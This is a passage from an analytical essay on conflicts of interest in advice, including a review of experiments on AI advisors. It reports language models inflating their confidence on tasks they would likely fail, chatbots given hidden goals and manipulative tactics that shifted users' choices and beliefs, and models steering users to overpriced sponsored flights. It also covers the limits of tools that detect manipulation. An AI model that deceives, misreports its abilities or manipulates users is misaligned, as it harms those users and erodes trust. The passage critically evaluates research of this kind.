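The coins were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved receivers towards the truth, and discounting it moved them away. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each receiver kept the same advisor throughout, and conflicted advisors in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. Disclosure raised the average suggestion from $236,138 to $255,394. Receivers more than doubled their discount, from about $11,000 to $26,000, but their pay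 still fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, compared with $1.86 when the advisor had no conflict. The advisors' pay rose from $2.67 to $2.98, a difference that could be due to chance.

Calling these receivers credulous would be harsh, because they adjusted in the right direction when warned. But the warning gave only the direction of the advisor's interest, and they needed to know how much to subtract. Even a receiver who had learned the right discount from advisors with hidden conflicts would have subtracted too little, because the disclosure itself made the advice worse. By contrast, a buyer notified that this advisor recommends 90% of bad products could work out that they should decline.

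Some people also follow advice they don't believe. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which disclosure lowered people's trust but increased the pressure they felt to comply, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could refuse privately. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation to avoid offending the surgeon may have an accurate belief about its value. An investigator who looked only at the choice would wrongly conclude that the patient had trusted the advice, which is another reason to ask about beliefs.

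Disclosing a conflict of interest may itself create trust, because people take it as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted conflicted advice more when the advisor also had to say that the law required the disclosure.

### Why later experiments disagree

Disclosure doesn't always backfire. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. In the experiment with dominated funds, disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Cain and Banker discuss three sets of experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, receivers got feedback and advisors could build reputations. In another, by Church and Kuang, receivers could have a bad advisor punished. In the third, Sah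 appealed to the professional norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisors a very narrow range for the true value. Many advisors gave advice outside that range, so the feedback often proved that they had lied. A doctor who recommends an unnecessary drug can usually say that it seemed a reasonable choice, and may well believe it. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but a later experiment supports his argument.

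Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied how reputations affect advice that nobody can prove dishonest. In each round, advisors estimated the value of two jars of coins from photographs. They earned $0.75 for each receiver who chose to consult them, and another $0.50 if that receiver then picked jar A. Receivers learned the value of the jar they picked and got a rough indication of the other's, then rated the advisor from one to five stars. Later receivers saw the average rating. Advisors showed little sign of favouring jar A until receivers were told about the $0.50, when they did favour it, in a way that receivers found hard to detect. The study had only 72 participants, but it suggests that a reputation system can discipline advisors by itself, and that adding a disclosure can weaken this effect.

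The value of a warning also depends on what the receiver can do instead of relying on the advisor. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) gave new participants simulated advice based on the averages from the coin-jar experiment, so that only the receivers' behaviour could vary. Disclosure tended to help when the advisor knew little more than the receiver, and to hurt when the advisor knew much more, since receivers then had little other information to use. It also helped when an unbiased advisor was available, and access to one improved estimates more than anything else he tested. But participants were poor judges of when they needed one. A receiver who ignores a warning when a second opinion is available has therefore been more careless than one who has nobody else to ask.

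Disclosure can also help before any advice is given. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could help if advisors were able to avoid the conflict. An investigator who studied only the advisors who still had a conflict would miss that benefit.

### How honest advisors usually are

A receiver who knows nothing about a particular advisor can still know how advisors generally behave. In laboratory games, advisors are more honest than theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the model in which Sally reports her ability to Rayco. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when the conflict was larger. But their messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication. Average payoffs for both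 senders and receivers were still very close to those predicted.

So a receiver who trusts more than equilibrium theory predicts does not necessarily do worse than it predicts. But the result doesn't show that these receivers trusted the right amount. If the messages carried more information than predicted and receivers earned no more than predicted, they probably failed to use some of that information. They may therefore have had a response loss compared with the best use of the actual messages, even though they had none compared with the equilibrium.

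Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, studied the causes of overcommunication, partly with a simple game. A sender sees whether a colour is blue or green, each equally likely, and can tell the receiver that it is blue, that it is green, or that it is either. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The payoffs are:

| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff if blue | Receiver's payoff if blue | Sender's payoff if green | Receiver's payoff if green |
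|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the messages convey no information. A sender who sees green has a reason to hide it, because they would earn only 10 if the receiver knew. The receiver always chooses Z, and both earn 50.

Real people may not reason that far. Level-k models assume that each person thinks a limited number of steps ahead, starting from a naive form of behaviour such as telling the truth. In this game, the steps could go as follows:

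- A level-0 sender tells the truth.
- A level-1 sender expects the receiver to take messages literally. This sender says "blue" when the colour is blue, but "either" when it is green, because a literal receiver responds with Z.
- A level-2 sender expects the receiver to realize that "either" means green, and so says "blue" every time.

A receiver who takes every message literally earns 80 on average from level-0 senders, 65 from level-1 senders and 45 from level-2 senders. Ignoring the messages, which is the equilibrium response, always earns 50. Even if no sender were level-0, literal belief would earn more than ignoring the messages as long as more than a quarter of senders were level-1 and the rest were level-2. Literal belief can therefore be the better choice against the senders a receiver is likely to meet, even though it looks naive in theory.

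To learn how people reasoned, Lafky and colleagues put them in teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions on how to play. Most senders did what was best for them given how they expected receivers to act, but those expectations rarely matched the equilibrium. The vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best choice given those expectations. Whether senders told the truth in a separate task with no receiver poorly predicted whether they told it in the game. They also behaved no differently when they knew that a round would count towards receivers' pay, so concern for the receiver seems to have mattered little.

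A receiver can rely on past honesty only to a limited extent. If senders are truthful because of what they expect receivers to do, they may stop when their expectations change. A salesperson who has dealt with thousands of customers may also think further ahead than a student playing a game for the first time. An investigator should therefore estimate the usual level of honesty by looking at advisors whose experience and incentives are similar to those of the advisor in question.

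All else being equal, a receiver has more reason to believe advice that people with opposing interests will also hear. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which one sender advises two receivers. If the sender can be honest with each receiver in private, it can also be honest with both in public, but the reverse is not true. A company might exaggerate its profits to investors and understate them to a trade union, but it can't do both with a single public figure.

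### What experience had shown

Repeated dealings give a receiver evidence about the particular advisor. One way to measure how well they used it is regret against the best fixed rule. A fixed rule assigns one action to each message and never changes, such as "buy whatever the advisor recommends". If m is the message in a round, s the state, a the receiver's action and u the payoff, then

regret = (highest total of u(r(m), s) that any fixed rule r would have earned) − (total of u(a, s)),

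where both totals cover the same rounds. Over 100 rounds at q = 0.9, the average totals are:

| Rule | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| Buy whatever the advisor recommends | −140 |
| Never buy | 0 |
| Buy everything | −200 |
| Buy only what the advisor does not recommend | −60 |
| Buy only good products (full information) | 400 |

The last row depends on the state as well as the message, so it is not a fixed rule in this sense. Never buying is the best of the other rows, so a buyer who always follows the advice has a regret of about 140. Compared with full information, the figure would be 540, but 400 of that is information loss, which experience could not have reduced.

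A buyer can have a regret of 140 without having been credulous throughout. After ten purchases from this advisor, 43% of followers would have broken even or made a profit, so they would have had no obvious reason to stop. A receiver who learns should have less regret per round as the record grows, so the later rounds are better evidence of whether the trust was unreasonable. Even after 100 rounds, though, following the advice would beat never buying in about 7% of records through luck.

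A customer who knows what kinds of advisor exist can learn much faster. The customer in the earlier example thinks that nine in ten advisors have q = 0.2 and the tenth has q = 0.9. The worse kind is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to recommend a bad product, and both kinds are equally likely to recommend a good one. When an advisor turns down a bad product, the customer should multiply the odds that the advisor is the better kind by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

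Suppose the first two recommendations are bad and the advisor has turned nothing down. The odds that the advisor is the worse kind rise from 1/9 to 4.5² / 9 = 2.25, and the chance that the next recommended product is good falls to 0.493. A customer who cares only about the next purchase should now decline. If the advisor had also turned down one product, the customer would have needed four bad recommendations to justify declining.

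So the same two bad purchases can be decisive for one buyer and uninformative for another, depending on what each had reason to expect. An investigator judging a short record has to consider what the buyer believed about advisors beforehand, but regret over a long record can be measured without assuming anything about those beliefs.

### Advisors who exploit a learning receiver

An advisor can exploit a receiver if the advisor knows how the receiver learns. Suppose that in each round an advisor recommends one of two products, one good and one bad, which look the same to the buyer. The buyer can place a full order, place a trial order, or decline. A full order earns the buyer 15 if the product is good and loses 15 if it is bad. A trial order earns 10 if the product is good and loses 5 if it is bad. The advisor's commission on the bad product is 6 for a full order and 5 for a trial order. The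 commission on the good product is 3 for a full order and 2 for a trial order.

If the buyer knew how often the advisor recommended the good product, the advisor could earn at most 4 per round on average. The advisor could earn this by recommending it two thirds of the time, which would be just enough to get full orders, or one third of the time, which would be just enough to get trial orders.

Now suppose that the buyer learns from experience, and always picks whichever option would have earned the most so far. The advisor can recommend the good product for 100 rounds and the bad one for the next 200:

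| Rounds | Product | Buyer's choice | Buyer's payoff | Advisor's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Good | Full order | 1,500 | 300 |
| 101–150 | Bad | Full order | −750 | 300 |
| 151–300 | Bad | Trial order | −750 | 750 |
| Total | | | 0 | 1,350 |

The advisor earns 4.5 per round instead of 4. The buyer earns nothing overall, but has no regret by the definition above. Placing a trial order every time or declining every time would also have earned 0, and placing a full order every time would have lost 1,500.

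Swap regret reveals the mistake by measuring how much the receiver would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they took it after a given message. This buyer lost money on all 150 trial orders and would have earned 750 more by declining them.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in some games an opponent can exploit learners who favour whatever has done best so far, even though their ordinary regret per round shrinks to zero. If the learner's swap regret per round also shrinks to zero, the opponent can't do better in the long run than by committing to a fixed strategy that the learner knows. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends these results to advisors with private information, where the receiver has to keep regret low for each message separately.

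When there are only two possible actions, such as buying and declining, low ordinary regret for each message implies low swap regret. Low swap regret limits what the advisor can gain by manipulating the learning process, but it doesn't guarantee the receiver a good outcome. In the main example, an advisor who could commit to a value of q would choose two thirds. At that value, the buyer is just willing to follow the advice and gets an average payoff of 0.

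### When the receiver must rely on advice to test it

A receiver who stops relying on an advisor may also stop learning about them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem for a user who can delegate tasks to an AI agent. The user can do a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee and risk failure. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. A strategic agent's only objective is the fee. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and sees its performance only if she delegates.

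In the two-period version of the model, complete honesty is never an equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report, so a strategic agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. Reputation does least to restrain the agents that users trust most. An agent with a very good reputation exaggerates on every task it will probably fail, because it would keep the user's trust after one failure. An agent with a weaker reputation may exaggerate on only some of these tasks.

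Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% was information loss and 29% was response loss.

Information loss made up 59% of the loss when one agent in ten was honest and 95% when nine in ten were, so in the second case taking reports at face value was close to the best response. Being more sophisticated helped the user only if their beliefs about agents were accurate. If all agents were strategic but more than 73% were able, the trusting user did better than a sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs, who turned down too many agents that would have succeeded. But if fewer than 64% were able, the trusting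 user would have done better without an agent. The users were modeled with formulas, so the figures measure the loss that different kinds of trust would cause, not how much people actually trust such reports.

### Who is responsible for the loss

Even when an investigator establishes that a buyer should have known better, people still disagree about whether the advisor is responsible for the part of the loss that a more careful buyer would have avoided.

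One view is that advisors should be judged by their effect on the actual receiver. An advisor who pushes bad products on a trusting customer does so because the customer is trusting, so it would be odd for that trust to count as an excuse. Excusing advisors on this basis would also reward them for seeking out the people least able to protect themselves, such as those who are ill, grieving or new to the market. The advisor already knows the product is bad and could prevent the loss by saying nothing, while the customer would have to investigate to avoid it. In the disclosure experiments, advisors gave worse advice when they knew the receiver had been warned, and their advice might get worse still if a warning also shifted legal responsibility to the receiver. Judging advisors by their effect also covers the many whose bias is unintentional.

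The opposing view is that the standard should be what a reasonable receiver would have done. An advisor who speaks to thousands of people can't foresee every misunderstanding. If two advisors give identical advice, it seems unfair to hold one responsible for a larger loss only because a careless customer happened to hear it. Advisors who had to answer for every misreading might hedge until their advice was useless, or stop giving it. That would hurt people who use imperfect advice well, such as the buyer who gains 1 per product at q = 0.5. Customers who never bore the losses from their own carelessness would also have less reason to check an advisor's record or get a second opinion.

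The two views call for different measurements. To apply the first, an investigator compares what this receiver earned with what the same receiver, with the same habits, would have earned from an honest advisor. To apply the second, the investigator replaces the actual receiver with one who makes sensible use of the evidence that was available. For a buyer who follows every recommendation at q = 0.9, the advisor's responsibility would be:

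| Evidence available to the buyer | Reasonable response | Loss per product, judged by the actual buyer | Loss per product, judged by a reasonable buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten advisors have q = 0.2 | Buy | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus two bad purchases and nothing turned down | Decline | 5.4 | 4 |
| A notice that this advisor has q = 0.9 | Decline | 5.4 | 4 |

The views give the same figure in the first row, because a reasonable buyer would have lost just as much. They differ by 1.4 in the other two rows, and only that part of the loss is in dispute.

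An investigator applying the reasonable-receiver standard should not expect people to work out the equilibrium, since a receiver who did so would ignore a lot of honest advice. The investigator also should not assume that people can tell from a vague disclosure how much to discount the advice. Either mistake would mean blaming receivers for losses they had no practical way to avoid.

Its best argument, that advisors can't foresee each customer's mistakes, can also be tested. An investigator could randomly describe customers to advisors as wary or trusting, then compare the advice. If advisors recommend more bad products to the customers described as trusting, they have foreseen the mistake and acted on it, and there is little reason to leave the 1.4 with the buyer. If both groups get the same advice, the case for using a reasonable receiver as the standard is much stronger.

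## Checking what experiments with AI advisors have shown about harm

Claims that AI advisors harm people rest on very different kinds of evidence. Some researchers asked people to rate options in an imaginary purchase, some watched what people did with a small bonus, and some studied only what a chatbot wrote. Six questions help a reader judge what a published claim supports:

1. What did the researchers measure? People may change a stated belief or a rating without changing what they do, and they may change what they do without losing money.
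2. What did they compare it with? The same result can look harmful next to honest advice and harmless next to no advice.
3. Did one group talk with an honest AI? If not, the effect of the AI's hidden aim is mixed up with the effect of talking to an AI at all.
4. What did participants know about the advisor's incentive? People who had no reason to suspect a conflict were not credulous to follow the advice.
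5. Can anyone calculate the best response? This takes a payoff for every choice and some knowledge of how the advisor's messages relate to the facts. Only 10 of the 39 older experiments that Hullman and colleagues examined gave participants enough information to identify the best choice.
6. Did the researchers record what the advisor gained? Without that, a study can show a loss but not a transfer.

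The experiment with dominated funds answers most of these questions well, because investors made a real choice between providers whose fees the researchers knew. Most of the better-known experiments answer fewer of them.

### Ratings and beliefs without a payoff

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine being a user with three decisions to make. Half the participants decided on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had four options, including one that the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated each option out of 10, talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the options again.

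The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions. One version had to serve the user. Another had the hidden goal of promoting one particular bad option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The results for purchases were:

| | Neutral AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option or stayed with it | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
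| Rating of the best option, before and after | 6.22, 7.22 | 6.41, 5.81 | 6.49, 5.15 |
| Rating of the promoted option, before and after | 5.53, 5.74 | 5.54, 7.04 | 5.89, 7.55 |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral group in the first row, but the detailed results give 28.3%, and only the second figure makes the group's percentages add up to 100. For emotional problems, 12.8% switched to a harmful option with the neutral AI, compared with about 42% with either of the other AIs.

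The difference is too large to be due to chance. The researchers' test treated the three answers from each person as independent, which overstates its precision, but the result for purchases would remain significant even if each person's three answers had been perfectly correlated. The comparison between the two manipulative versions is much less precise. With about 38 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a 10-point rise or fall in the rate caused by the list of tactics.

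These percentages don't measure a loss, because nobody bought anything and participants' pay didn't depend on which option they preferred. The first row also includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, who may have ended up no worse off. The experiment shows at most that a hidden goal can change which option people say they prefer in an imaginary decision.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs instead. Each of 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden goal in two of the six groups, a benign hidden goal in two, and no hidden goal in the other two.

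People whose chatbot had a harmful goal had twice the odds of moving towards the belief the chatbot favoured. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. For example, it raises a 30% chance to 46%.

Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points across all six groups, counting movement in either direction. The standardized effect that Shen and colleagues report implies a net movement of only about 3 points, although opposite movements in different groups may have cancelled out. No group answered twice without a conversation in between, so some of the 15.7 points may come from people placing the slider differently the second time.

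The researchers also had no way to check whether the statements were true. One was that AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning. Someone who agrees with this more strongly after talking with a manipulative chatbot may have moved closer to the truth or further from it, and there is no Bayesian posterior to compare their belief with. So Shen and colleagues show that a hidden goal influenced which way beliefs moved, but not that it made them less accurate.

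### What the control group changes

The size of the harm in the purchase experiment depends on the comparison. The average rating of the best option fell by 0.60 with the manipulative AI, which had a hidden goal, and rose by 1.00 with the neutral AI. The manipulative AI therefore left the best option 1.60 points worse off than honest advice did, but more than half of that gap is help that participants missed rather than damage to their initial opinion. By contrast, nearly all of the difference for the promoted option comes from the manipulative AI, which raised its rating by 1.50, compared with 0.21 for the neutral AI. Participants' first ratings are only a rough substitute for a group without advice, since people might have changed their minds just by thinking for longer.

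The largest set of experiments did not include an honest AI for comparison. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a stable and a risky fund, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was told not to deceive. Another third talked with the same model under instructions to use manipulative cues, such as false promises. The rest read cards that argued mostly for one side.

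The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The underlying percentages are easier to interpret:

| | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: view became much stronger | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Policy: view became much stronger | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Health: view became much stronger | 58 | 50 | 59 |
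| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |

The "much stronger" rows cover people who already leaned towards the promoted side or had no preference, and the "changed sides" rows cover those who leaned the other way.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. Compared with the cards, the AI told to manipulate had an odds ratio for making a view much stronger of 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. Yet this AI strengthened 49% of views in finance and 59% in health. The ratios differ because the cards strengthened only 17% of views in finance but 58% in health. The finance cards presented analysts' opinions, while the health cards presented reviews from a supposed focus group, which people may have found more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. The health result shows only that the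 chatbot was no more persuasive than the cards, which were themselves persuasive, and doesn't show that people are well protected from bad health advice.

Because every group received one-sided information, the experiments can't show how much worse the AI's advice was than honest advice. An honest conversation about funds might have changed many people's minds too. The researchers also picked the AI's side at random, and neither side was wrong, so someone who moved money from a risky fund to a stable one was influenced but didn't necessarily lose anything. The studies are good evidence that a conversation with a partisan AI can change opinions more than partisan text does, at least on some subjects. Results for participants in India usually differed from those for participants in Britain and the United States, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

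### What people knew about the incentive

In all three of these projects, participants learned about the AI's hidden goal only afterwards, and few had guessed it. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions after the purchase decisions, 13% of the people whose AI had a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose AI also had the list of tactics. Most people in both groups called the AI helpful. Nothing had warned them of a conflict, so they were not being gullible when they followed its advice. These experiments measure how far people can be led when the conflict is secret, which differs from seeing a labelled advertisement or hearing a broker disclose a commission.

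*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the belief study, tested the effect of warning people. All 488 participants sought advice from the same kind of chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, and 238 of them also saw on-screen warnings that identified manipulative replies and explained what goal those replies might serve. Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, adjusted for topic, is about 8 to 16 points.

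That effect is well supported, because the only planned difference between the two groups was the warnings. The 15.3 points are harder to interpret. Participants chose from the topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence had been lowest. Some of those ratings would have been low by chance, and would have risen without any conversation if participants had been asked again. This regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't undermine the difference between them, but it does affect the headline claim that warnings reduced belief change by 78%. If it accounted for 3 points in each group, the warnings would have removed 98% of the remaining change.

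The 15.3 points are not comparable with the 15.7 in the earlier study, because the first figure is the net movement towards the chatbot's goal and the second counts movement in both directions.

The experiment's design limits how far the result applies to real products. The warnings drew on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which showed the tactic it had chosen. A company without access to that plan would have to detect manipulation from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about 100 replies, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them.

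The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so the warnings may have helped people recognize bad advice or made them distrust everything the chatbot produced. An investigator could find out by adding a group with an honest advisor and the same warning system, including its occasional false alarms. If people then rejected good advice as well, the warnings could leave them worse off overall, like the buyer who distrusts every advisor and so never gets a good product.

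The study also doesn't show what people would have done with the advice. The warnings lowered participants' belief in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations. Their stated intention to act on the advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations, so people may come to distrust an advisor without fully rejecting its advice.

### When advice did not change donations

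*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average was £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after one with another participant, and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisors, and only about 423 people made a donation decision.

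The data support a weaker claim than the paper's full title, which states that neither kind of advice changes incentivised behaviour. The £4.60 gap in donations between AI advice and no advice has a standard error of about £2.90, so the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by £10, a third of the average, or raising them by £1.

Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for human advisors, and found its advice considerably more convincing. From those ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that AI advice influences donations much more than human advice does.

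There are three obvious explanations for why this experiment found so little when the others found so much.

#### The advisor's aim

ChatGPT had no hidden goal. Its instructions only described the decision and asked it to stay on topic, and the researchers truthfully told participants that there was no deception. It affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Because it mostly went along with participants in conversation, they had little reason to change their plans.

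#### The stakes

Having their own money at stake may make people harder to influence, but it is evidently not enough to protect them from an advisor with an aim. Investors in the dominated-fund experiment had real money at stake, and the share of correct decisions still changed by 53 percentage points depending on which provider the neutral chatbot promoted. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues as evidence that language models can be more persuasive than humans who have a financial incentive to persuade. In that experiment, advisors argued for true or false answers to a quiz, and receivers earned money for correct answers, so each wrong answer had a known cost, unlike in the belief studies.

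The stakes in these experiments are all small, though. A mistake about the funds cost a few pence, and participants had only a chance of winning the £97.

#### The outcome

Stated beliefs may simply be easier to change than behaviour. The Google DeepMind studies offer the best test, because the same participants gave their opinions and then made decisions about a bonus. They could donate part of it to a group that shared their view of the policy, invest it in the funds they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of the supplement:

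| | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: donated to the promoted side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI told to manipulate changed people's opinions more than their actions. In finance, it raised the share of people who changed sides by 30 percentage points and the share who invested by 10. In policy, it raised the share who changed sides by 18 points and the share who donated by 3. Only the differences in finance were statistically significant. The rise in donations may partly count the change in opinion again, because participants were always offered a group that shared their final view.

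Investing the bonus wasn't a loss, either. Participants in Britain could put £1 into their chosen funds, and the researchers told them it would double, stay the same or halve, depending on how those funds had performed in the past. That is a good bet for anyone who thinks doubling is more than half as likely as halving. The researchers never carried out the investment, and they had invented the funds, the charities and the supplements. The decisions therefore show what people were willing to do with money they believed was theirs, but they don't measure how much money people lost by following bad advice.

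The donation experiment also had only 129 to 150 decisions in each group, compared with more than 1,000 in each finance group. It would have had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on investing.

Of the three explanations, the advisor's aim has the strongest support. The dominated-fund experiment shows that an AI with an aim can change paid choices, and the conversations about donations show that ChatGPT rarely pushed in any direction. The choice of outcome probably also contributed. No experiment here varied the stakes while keeping the advisor the same, so their effect remains untested. To test the effect of the aim, an investigator could repeat the donation experiment with three versions of the AI: one with a hidden goal of raising donations, one with a goal of lowering them, and one with no goal. The investigator could then test the effect of the stakes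 by varying the size of the prize.

### What a study of messages alone cannot say

Collecting an AI's messages is much cheaper than recruiting people to read them, so many evaluations examine only the messages. This is a problem because an AI that uses more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily change more minds. In the Google DeepMind studies, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies on policy questions from the AI told to use them and 8.8% of those from the AI given only a hidden goal, but the two changed about the same share of minds (49% and 46%). Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less.

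The counts are also uncertain because another language model identified the cues. It labelled 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, so an evaluation that relies on simulated users may overestimate how often an AI tries to manipulate real people.

Shen and colleagues compared scores from several existing methods for detecting manipulation with how far each person's belief had moved. Almost all of the correlations were close to zero. The strongest was 0.14, for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. They also asked four language models to predict each participant's final belief from the conversation. The best model was off by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for every participant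 would have been only slightly less accurate than the best model, and about as accurate as the other three.

We can still learn a lot about an advisor from its messages. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend one of two flights. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the chatbot's owner a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other and was otherwise equivalent. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who appeared well off and 49% of those who appeared disadvantaged.

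This is strong evidence about how those models handled a conflict of interest under those instructions. It isn't a measure of harm, because no one received the recommendations. Suppose that the cheaper flight costs $300 and the sponsored one $550, the airline pays a commission of 10%, and the chatbot recommends the sponsored flight 83% of the time:

| How users respond | Average loss per user | Average commission |
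|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys the recommended flight | $207.50 | $45.65 |
| One in five buys it, and the rest buy the cheaper flight | $41.50 | $9.13 |
| Everyone compares prices and buys the cheaper flight | $0 | $0 |

The messages are the same in all three rows. To find out which row is closest to reality, an investigator would have to show the recommendations to people who are choosing a flight. The investigator would also need a control group, because some travellers would have bought the more expensive flight without any advice. In some of their tests, Wu and colleagues calculated what the user and the company would each gain, but they assumed, as in the first row, that the user buys whatever the chatbot recommends.

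Their design would make the rest of the measurement fairly easy. The flights differ only in price, so the sponsored one is a dominated option, and anyone who buys it loses the difference in price. The tournament between language models recorded payoffs for both senders and receivers, but its receivers were models too, so it can't supply the missing data on how people respond.

### The studies side by side

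The table applies the six questions to each study. "Honest AI" here means an AI with no hidden goal or with instructions to put the user first.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Honest AI? | What participants knew of the incentive | Best response | Advisor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of imaginary options | Neutral AI | Yes | Nothing | Best option defined, but no payoffs | Notional points, no money |
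| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and use of a small bonus | One-sided cards | Only with simulated users | Nothing | Not computable | Not recorded |
| Shen and colleagues | Stated beliefs | AI with a benign goal or none | Yes | Nothing | Not computable | Not recorded |
| Smith and colleagues | Stated beliefs and ratings of the AI | Same AI without warnings | No | About half saw warnings | Not computable | Not recorded |
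| Maier and colleagues | Donations from a possible prize | Human advice and no advice | Yes, the only AI | That there was no deception | No correct amount | No conflict, so none |
| Wu and colleagues | Chatbots' recommendations | Other models and instructions | Yes, in some tests | No human participants | Buy the cheaper flight | Calculated in some tests, assuming a purchase |
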